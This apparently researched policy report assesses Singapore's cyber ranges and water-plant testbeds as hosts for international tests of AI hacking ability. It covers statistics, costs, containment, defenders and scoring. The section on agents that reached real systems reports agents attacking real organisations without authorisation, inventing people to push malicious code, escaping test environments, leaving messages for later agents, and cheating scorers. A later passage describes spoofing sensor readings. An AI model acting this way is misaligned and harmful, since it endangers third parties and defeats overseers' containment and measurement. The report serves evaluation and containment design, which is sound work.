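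The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and its builders tried to secure it properly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that administrators work from a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine has software that blocks malware. The agent gets no login details and has to obtain the scrambled form of the research network's administrator password. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the builders did not plant a route to it and that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards off.

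The table combines results for the older ranges from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). GPT-5.5's first result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the Zero Energy counts come from journalist Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column is calculated from the counts.

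| Range | Model | Complete solutions | True success rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
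| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5; Mythos Preview, April version | None | Number of runs not stated |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Number of runs not stated |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The model's first failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck among the office computers and never reached the industrial part. A Singaporean test could avoid this problem by starting some runs inside the control network, where iTrust's remote users already begin, and scoring the office and industrial parts separately.

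GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was also hard to interpret at first, because nobody could be sure that a complete route to the goal existed until another model succeeded. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design and found no such route. On a range with a planted route, engineers can replay the known attack before each batch of runs to check that it still works. But a planted weakness is a poor test of the strongest models. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability, for instance, requires attacks on hardened targets. Singapore would probably want one range with a planted route and one without.

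A hard range also doesn't stay hard for long. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In February, UK AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would roughly double while engineers were building the range, so a single construction grant would not keep a test useful.

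### How many runs are enough?

If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% Wilson interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three successes in ten runs, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it is about 31% to 83%. These intervals overlap so much that ten runs are barely enough to tell the models apart. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time.

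UK AISI called the newer version stronger. The newer version's result on The Last Ones is weak evidence for that, but it also solved Cooling Tower three times, while the earlier version never solved it. A tester needs about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

Counting completed steps gives more information per run than counting solutions. Mythos Preview's three solutions in April, against none for Opus 4.6, could easily have been luck, since a gap that large would occur about 21% of the time between equal models. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. But the steps are not equally hard, and an agent that gets stuck on one cannot try the next, so two models six steps apart may differ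 only in whether they can get past one obstacle.

Large differences between models show up in few runs, so it doesn't take 42 attempts to see that both Astra models are better than GPT-5.6 Sol at Zero Energy. The two Astra models can't be distinguished by success rate, but they can be by time, since the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

The number of runs can vary between models. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise. This would help a laboratory with little machine time.

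### One plant or fifty copies

Suppose Singapore tests five models ten times each, and each run takes one eight-hour working day. On a single physical plant, the tests would take 50 working days, or ten weeks. With 42 runs per model, they would take 210 working days, which is most of a working year.

Even this assumes that the plant is ready every morning. SWaT can take six hours to fill from empty, so a run that drains it could take up most of the next day as well. Eight hours may also be too short for a run. If a run took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, it would need more than five working days of plant time, and somebody would have to pause the agent every evening.

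Virtual copies can run at the same time. Fifty copies of a network with 20 computers need 1,000 virtual machines, which is about what NCL said it could simulate when it opened. If each simulated computer got a whole physical machine, NCL's 300 nodes would hold 15 copies at a time, and the 50 runs would take four days. Both figures assume that nobody else is using the laboratory. UK AISI must have used parallel copies, because it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and twelve runs of that length don't fit into four days one after another.

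Using the plant would also cost more than running the models, at least if a run costs about as much as it does on a range like The Last Ones. A run there with Opus 4.6 cost UK AISI about $85, so 50 would cost about $4,250. Fifty days on SWaT at iTrust's price for government agencies would cost S$18,850 if the price is per day and about S$151,000 if it is per hour.

It would make sense to try attacks on a twin first and take only each model's best one to the plant, much as Antonioli and Tippenhauer did with a single attack. That would take five days. The testers should also bring a few attacks that failed on the twin, because a simplified twin can make an attack look harder or easier than it is.

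### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without authorisation, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

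UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. OpenAI's agents did escape their test environment the same month, when they broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has reported incidents of its own.

Nine of the ten British runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which UK AISI had run 43 times. That is about one run in five, under conditions that made such behaviour possible. UK AISI warned that it couldn't tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, but anyone planning 50 runs should still expect an agent to try something outside the rules. Newer models may not behave better, since UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

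NCL could isolate an agent fairly simply by running it on a cluster without internet access, as it has already done with malware. But most leading models run in their makers' data centres, so the agent would usually need a connection to its model. That connection should carry only the model's text and the results of its commands. UK AISI presumably did something like this with Zero Energy, where it tested OpenAI's models with the internet off.

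iTrust's remote access is a bigger problem, because the agent would run on the user's own computer, where iTrust can't contain it. For an AI test, iTrust should run the agent on a machine in its own laboratory and let foreign testers watch.

Outside contractors make it easier to overlook mistakes. In July, another organisation had versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without the usual filters, and both companies depended on the network settings it chose. A Singaporean test might involve an AI company, the Singapore AISI, NCL or iTrust, and a private firm to build the network. Each might assume that another had checked the router.

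Something similar happened with Zero Energy. UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security, but a router error remained. Help Net Security reported that the error let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines from the start. The agents still had no passwords, so the results remain impressive, but they show what a model can do from inside a network rather than how it gets in. UK AISI plans stronger isolation and two starting positions for the next version, according to Vishal Mathur.

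Before AI agents run on a Singapore range, someone who didn't build it should try to break out of it. UK AISI has also used AI models to search its own research platform for configuration errors. The contract should name one person who can stop every run without asking the other parties.

A sound test also needs monitoring. The July activity lasted from the 25th to the 28th before UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that by November, UK AISI was separately monitoring the agents to keep them within the test. On a physical plant, an hour may be too long, since a pump can run dry in minutes. The stop button should therefore cut power to the pumps directly, without going through the controllers the agent is attacking.

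The July runs also violated the Wilson interval's assumption that runs are independent. One agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website for other agents, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the virtual machines doesn't remove anything left outside the range.

Finally, some of the agents had faulty instructions, which led them to conclude that they could not solve the task within the rules. UK AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents with correct instructions also broke them. The faulty puzzles in the international joint test only spoiled the scores, but the same kind of mistake on a range with an open connection could harm somebody.

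### How the Singaporean facilities compare

In the table, "documented" means that published accounts show the facility can meet the need, and "partial" means that they show it can meet part of the need. "Not public" means that no published account of the feature turned up, though the feature may still exist.

| Need | NCL | Physical plants | Digital twins | Military range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Documented | Partial: remote users connect by VPN | Partial: can run on separate laptops | Not public |
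| Realistic network | Partial: computers but little industrial equipment | Partial: real equipment but no office network | Partial: some devices missing | Documented |
| Active defenders | Partial: has hosted an exercise | Partial: mostly observers in the contest | Documented | Documented |
| Full logs | Partial: users collect some themselves | Documented | Partial | Not public |
| Fast reset | Documented | Partial: takes hours | Documented | Not public |
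| Many repeated runs | Documented | Partial: one copy of each plant | Documented | Not public |
| Unfamiliar layout | Partial: users can design their own | Partial: SWaT is very well known, the 5G and ship replicas less so | Partial: copies of known plants | Not public, which helps |
| Scoring by steps | Not public | Partial: contest objectives | Not public | Not public |
| Human baseline | Not public | Partial: contest records | Not public | Not public |
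| Secure model access | Partial: has graphics processors | Not public | Not public | Not public |

No single option is good enough alone, but NCL and the twins complement each other well. NCL could host an office network where the agent starts, and connect that network to virtual controllers and simulated tanks. iTrust and NCL already work together as CyberSG Labs, so they could build this without a new institution, though it would still take a good deal of work. Ghanem pointed out that the clues in a realistic range have to be consistent across the whole network. For example, a document on one computer should reveal something true about another.

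NCL could improve on the British range in one respect. UK AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. NCL can lend out whole physical machines, so a few important Windows computers could run directly on the hardware with Credential Guard on, though they would take longer to reset.

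### Defenders who notice

Singapore could contribute most on defence. The Last Ones had no defenders, and Zero Energy had only automatic protection. The NCSC therefore cautioned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Singapore's armed forces train such teams every year and set them against AI agents in November 2026.

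Using human defenders in every run would be expensive, since four people covering 50 eight-hour runs would work 1,600 hours. They would also know exactly where to look by the tenth run, so the model tested last would face the best defence.

A cheaper method is to run all the attacks against the same automatic defences and record everything. Analysts who haven't seen the network before could later do a timed search of the logs, mixed with logs from days without an attack. This would show whether a good team would have noticed the agent, and how long it would have taken. It wouldn't show whether the team could have stopped the agent, because a recorded agent can't react. To test that, the armed forces could add a few live runs, each with a new team.

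The scoring could also penalize noisy attacks. In April, an agent on The Last Ones faced no penalty for setting off alarms. iTrust's contest already rewards attackers who cause few alerts, and a range could end a run after a serious alert. But the detectors would have to rarely go off during normal use, or false alarms would end agents' runs.

The agent would also need realistic traffic to hide in. NCL's OctoBot would have to send e-mails, open files and make mistakes for its traffic to resemble an office's.

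### A plant the models may already know

SWaT is so well documented that a model may recall from its training data, rather than work out during the test, that the LIT301 level reading controls pump P101. The test would then overstate the model's ability to explore an unfamiliar plant.

The testers could start by asking the model about SWaT without giving it tools or documents. If it answers correctly, they know it has seen the material. If it doesn't, they can't be sure it hasn't, because a model may fail to recall something when asked and still use it later.

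A better check is to build two versions of the twin, one of which keeps SWaT's layout. In the other, the engineers change the names, the order of the tanks, the thresholds at which pumps start and the division of work between controllers. Changing only the names wouldn't be enough, because a model could easily recognise six treatment stages in a familiar order. If a model does much better on the first version, some of its skill comes from memory. Ten runs of each would again be too few, since even eight successes against four could be due to chance.

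NCL's partners already have software, SG-ML, for making new electric power layouts, so the testers could write new files for each round and keep them private. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of hacking scenarios that the company keeps private for the same reason. Water plants have no equally convenient tool, so iTrust's engineers would have to change the twin by hand.

A new layout may not stay secret for long, because each time an agent reads a file on the range, the file's contents go to the company that runs the model. The contract would have to forbid the company from training on them, and the testers would still be wise to replace the layout regularly.

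The agent may also work out where it is. An agent that UK AISI put in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its recent research. Computer names containing "SUTD" or "SWaT" would reveal the location much faster, so the engineers should remove them from everything the agent can see.

### Scoring what happened to the water

UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. An industrial range gives an agent an unusual way to cheat, because the agent may control the instruments. If the goal is to make a tank overflow and the scorer reads the water level from the control network, the agent can send a false reading without making the tank overflow.

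The scorer therefore needs a measurement that the agent can't reach. On SWaT, this could be a float switch with its own cable. On a digital twin, the scorer can read the simulated physics directly. EPICTWIN already separates the simulated measurements from the control network, which would make this easier.

The steps should describe effects, such as reaching the engineer's workstation, reading a controller's program, changing one value or keeping a pump running. A list of specific commands would penalise an agent that achieves the same effect another way. Each step should leave a trace that a program can check, so people need to review only the unclear cases.

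A twin is less useful for finding flaws in the controllers, since its virtual controllers don't run the manufacturers' software. This limitation may become important, because GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in tests on real products, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Singapore doesn't need a whole water plant to test this ability, as iTrust's portable training set contains real controllers and NiCE already examines single products. But iTrust and NiCE would both need a procedure for telling the manufacturer what the agent found and for keeping the logs secret until the flaw is fixed.

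### People for comparison

UK AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. It timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter tasks and estimated the rest. Singapore could measure more of these times, because dozens of red teams sign up for iTrust's contest every year.

The existing contest results are not a suitable human baseline because the finalists had four hours, documents and a judge to ask for permission, while an AI agent might get 40 hours and no documents. For a fair comparison, iTrust could give some teams the same altered twin, starting point and time limit as the agents. It should let the teams use their usual tools but no AI models, or at least record which models they use. Ten teams would give only a rough baseline, with uncertainty intervals as wide as those for ten runs of a model. Paying ten experts for 20 hours each would be affordable, but finding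 ten who are available may be harder.

### Getting the right model

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards. No published agreement gives the Singapore AISI similar access. If the Singapore AISI tested the public version, a low score might mean only that the model had refused the tasks.

The Singapore AISI could begin with models that anyone can download. UK AISI found in July that these performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that their safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. NCL could perhaps run one on its own graphics processors with no outside connection, but the largest open models need many processors, and NCL hasn't published how many it has.

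A successful first round would also help in negotiations with the AI companies, which have good reason to hesitate before giving an unprotected model to a laboratory that has never contained one. Logs from 50 runs in which the agents stayed inside the range would be better evidence of containment than a written promise.

The military range might already meet most of these needs, because the armed forces have the defenders, the office networks and some experience of running agents. MINDEF could let outsiders judge the range without revealing the layout of any network by publishing the number of runs, the agents' starting position, the share of runs in which they reached each stage, and how it kept them inside the range.

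## What speaks for and against opening them to international AI testing?

No government, institute or scholar seems to have proposed Singapore as a host for shared tests of AI hacking ability. The arguments below come from official statements, research on related questions and the facilities' record, and nobody in Singapore has had to defend or answer them yet. The strongest argument for opening the facilities is their industrial equipment. The most serious difficulty is that AI companies have little reason to let Singapore test their unreleased models.

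### The nearest proposals

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as hosts for "policy backchannels", private lines of communication that governments could use in a crisis involving AI and cyberattacks. Such diplomacy needs trust and privacy but does not need a water-plant testbed. However, Chatham House argues that past cyber crises showed the need for technical authority and trusted information, and test results that several governments accept would help to provide both.

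Paris Peace Forum (2026) proposes an international effort to collect reports of how people actually misuse AI. It argues that most work of the past three years has gone into testing what models can do, while reporting has lagged behind. This reasoning is a mild argument against a new test centre.

Other proposals are more general. PYMNTS describes a paper by three scholars at the Center for International Governance Innovation on a joint international laboratory for advanced AI. Casper and Mindermann call for secure places to test models, but don't suggest a location in their section on the subject.

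Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, has come closest to making an official offer. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) listed cybersecurity and "real-world testing in complex urban environments" among the things Singapore could contribute. She didn't mention cyber ranges and may have been thinking of AI in hospitals or on the roads.

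### What Singapore could offer

No AI safety institute is known to own anything like SUTD's connected water and power plants. Most published tests of AI hacking ability take place on ordinary computers, so they can't show whether an agent that reaches a pump controller could do anything useful with it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI institutes could work more efficiently if they divided up the risks instead of each investing a little in all of them. Industrial systems would be a natural speciality for Singapore, but so far it has specialised in languages. According to the digital ministry's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, Singapore co-leads the testing track of the institutes' network and worked with Japan to test whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages.

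Singapore has partners to ask, including the British and Korean institutes, and iTrust already rents its plants to outsiders. Singapore also has good relations with foreign militaries. When it hosted Defence Cyber Marvel, a British air marshal called it an ideal location for an exercise of that size, The Straits Times reported. But that exercise was a week of training for people, while a host for AI tests also has to contain another party's software. Singapore has no public record of doing that for a foreign partner.

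### Between Washington and Beijing

Singapore has wanted to be neutral ground for some time. Chan Chun Sing, then education minister, presented the country as a trusted and neutral place to develop AI while the US and China compete (Chia, 2024, *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*). Chan is now defence minister, so he oversees the military range. By June 2026, companies from both countries were opening offices in Singapore, and Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, asked whether it could become Asia's neutral AI hub.

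The Singapore Consensus shows what this neutrality can achieve. Its steering committee included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. However, agreeing on research priorities requires very little of a company. In a shared hacking test, it would have to let outsiders see what its model can do to a power grid.

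Singapore's neutrality may even make it harder to get the models. An American company that lends an unprotected model to a laboratory with Chinese visitors takes a risk it wouldn't take in London. Singapore could keep the Americans and Chinese apart, with separate machines and staff and in separate weeks, but it would then be running two national test programmes in one building. Its good relations with both countries would be more useful for work that involves no secrets, such as agreeing on how to score an attack or what to report after an escape. Casper and Mindermann count some risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest" in which rivals lose little by cooperating.

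### Defence secrets

MINDEF helped found iTrust and owns CyTEC. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that countries that build shared infrastructure on top of national infrastructure may have to give adversaries sensitive details. This risk seems small for iTrust's plants at SUTD, because researchers have published their layouts for years. It is serious at CyTEC, where a foreign company's model would be given details of networks based on Singapore's real ones.

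The simplest option is to exclude CyTEC from international testing. Foreign testers could not use its network, but its military analysts could still help by going to the university and searching the logs there.

AI trials on military ranges have some precedent. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) describes American researchers running an AI network sensor on a US range during a National Guard exercise. But the sensor was a domestic, defensive tool. Singapore has become less secretive. In October 2025 it announced that it would share classified threat intelligence with the owners of selected critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *'A very significant shift'*. Those owners run Singapore's own essential services, so this is weak evidence of how the government would treat a foreign laboratory.

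### Records that could help an attacker

iTrust already gives away recordings of attacks on its plants, so one might think that a few more would do no harm. The logs of a successful AI agent would be much more useful to a criminal than a table of water levels. They would contain every command in order, the reasoning behind it and perhaps an unknown flaw in a controller that real utilities use. Someone could give them to a weaker model as instructions.

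The testers could publish only how far each model got and withhold the commands, but then outsiders couldn't check the results. A few trusted institutes could check them under terms like those in a recent agreement between a MINDEF agency and Google Cloud Security. The Straits Times' *Sharing ‘weak signals’ early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics* (2026) reports that the agreement sets out what each side must do when they exchange data and how they must protect sensitive information. The agreement covers live threats, but test logs raise much the same problems.

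Secrecy also protects less than it used to. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced an open set of ranges on which AI systems have exploited real web flaws, moved through company-like networks and altered their attack code to get past a computer's defences. An attacker who wants to practise on office networks doesn't need Singapore's logs. The logs would probably be more useful for industrial attacks, because practice plants are much rarer.

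### Getting hold of the models

In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Singapore had to learn about the model second-hand; AsiaOne's *'A whole-of-country effort' to defend Singapore against AI-enabled threats* reported in May that the country was working with partners who had direct access.

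Access has since widened a little. Chatham House reported in June that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU, and that OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. So companies will let foreign governments use such models, but Singapore has less to bargain with than the EU, which is a huge market with its own AI law.

Teo told Parliament in October that the government asks for access where appropriate but doesn't require it, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. She argued that a rigid rule could lead companies to share less. That is probably right for a small country acting alone, but without a requirement, any test programme depends on the companies' goodwill.

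Singapore could join other countries in asking AI companies for access to unreleased models with their safeguards off. It and several other countries have already approached AI companies about transparency and cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Singapore could also work through Microsoft, with which it signed a memorandum in June to collaborate on AI safety and security. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that they would explore ways to test the most advanced models, but that is still a long way from such access.

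Otherwise, Singapore can test only downloadable models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the results beforehand, but the delay matters less for industrial systems. A water utility may keep the same controllers for 15 years, so a warning that arrives six months late is still useful.

### Singapore needs them too

Foreign testers would compete with domestic work for the same few specialists, and the national cybersecurity strategy of October 2026 will add to that work. CNA reported that Singapore intends to build up its ability to evaluate the best available models for its own defence, and to connect them securely to its defenders' tools and data. CSA is also still dealing with the consequences of the attack on the telecoms operators.

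The tests would compete much less for computers. Even if each round used NCL's whole cluster for four working days, three rounds a year would take only 12 days. The main burden would be the months of work needed to build, check and regularly change the networks.

But Singapore would need much of that work anyway. If its engineers build a range to choose an AI model for national defence, a foreign institute could use a version of it and share the cost. This would suit a government whose minister admits it cannot outspend the biggest spenders on AI. However, the foreign tests would be the first to stop in a national emergency. The government could sign a contract that gives partners a set number of weeks on the range each year and a new date if it cancels.

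### Why not leave it to the British?

A company with time for only one outside test would sensibly choose the British institute. That institute has £360 million in government funding, The Star reported, while the American one will receive about $10 million this year. Britain also has working ranges and a record of testing unreleased models. CEPA, a think tank, attributes the British institute's close partnership with the US government to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which Singapore doesn't belong.

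That is a good argument against building a second general test centre, but a weaker one against adding something the first lacks. Britain's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has produced few published results. An AI agent that succeeded there could try the same kind of attack on a real plant in Singapore.

A second laboratory would also be a check on the first. Singapore and South Korea got very different scores for one model on the same office tasks, and nobody would have noticed if only one of them had tested it. An expert cited by CEPA doubts that any one outside evaluator could set global standards.

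Another small state, the United Arab Emirates, has opened a national laboratory in Abu Dhabi with Cisco and another company to test AI models and agents before deployment, according to Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*. The UAE could probably buy industrial replicas too, but it would lack Singapore's decade of experience in attacking them.

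### Three ways to share

Foreign institutes could run copies of the digital twins at home, have the tests run for them in Singapore, or send their own teams. The choice matters because whoever runs the models tends to control the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that in all three published joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the three exercises. The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to the model, lead part of the work, analyse the results freely and have clear rights to publish.

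No published agreement sets terms for such tests in Singapore. The table gives one reasonable set.

| | Copies of the twins | Remote runs in Singapore | Visiting teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model? | The developer, or the institute if the model is downloadable | The developer, or NCL if the model is downloadable | The developer |
| Who holds the logs? | Each institute keeps its own | The Singaporean host, with copies for the partners | The visitors keep the agent's logs and iTrust the plant's, and they exchange them afterwards |
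| Who may publish? | Each institute, but without the plant's layout | The host and every partner, after time to fix any flaws | Either side, after the other has checked for secrets |
| Who is liable if an agent escapes? | The institute that ran it | The host, unless the developer broke the agreed terms | The visitors for what the agent does, iTrust if its isolation failed |

Sharing copies would be the easiest option to start, since iTrust has already supplied its water twin for Locked Shields. No model has to be moved, and even a small institute can run its own test. The main problem is keeping the layout secret, because one leak would spoil the test for everyone. If all ten institutes in the network had a copy, and each had a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. iTrust could give each institute a different layout, but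 then their scores would be harder to compare. A developer could also train its agents on a copy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* raises a similar worry that shared safety software may help advance AI capabilities.

With remote runs, the host would operate the agent on a machine in Singapore, and partners would choose the model and watch. This is the best arrangement for comparing models because they would all face the same network under the same conditions. It also gives the partners the least control and Singapore the most responsibility. If an agent broke into a hospital abroad, the hospital would first blame the laboratory the attack came from. After the British incidents in July, no host should start without an agreement on who would pay for such damage.

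A visiting team would bring its own agent and connect it to a model that stays in the developer's data centre. Such a visit is probably Singapore's best chance of seeing a leading model at work soon, because an institute that already has access to one could use that access during the visit if the developer agrees. Visits also suit the physical plants, where two weeks would be enough for the few runs worth doing.

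Each side records a different part of the test, so they can check each other's records. If the agent's log records that it opened a valve but the plant's log shows that the valve never moved, something is wrong. Liability is harder to divide, because a victim may have trouble suing a foreign government's institute. iTrust should therefore ask the visitors for insurance or a written promise to pay. Its own engineers should keep control of the stop button, since they know which pumps can't run dry.
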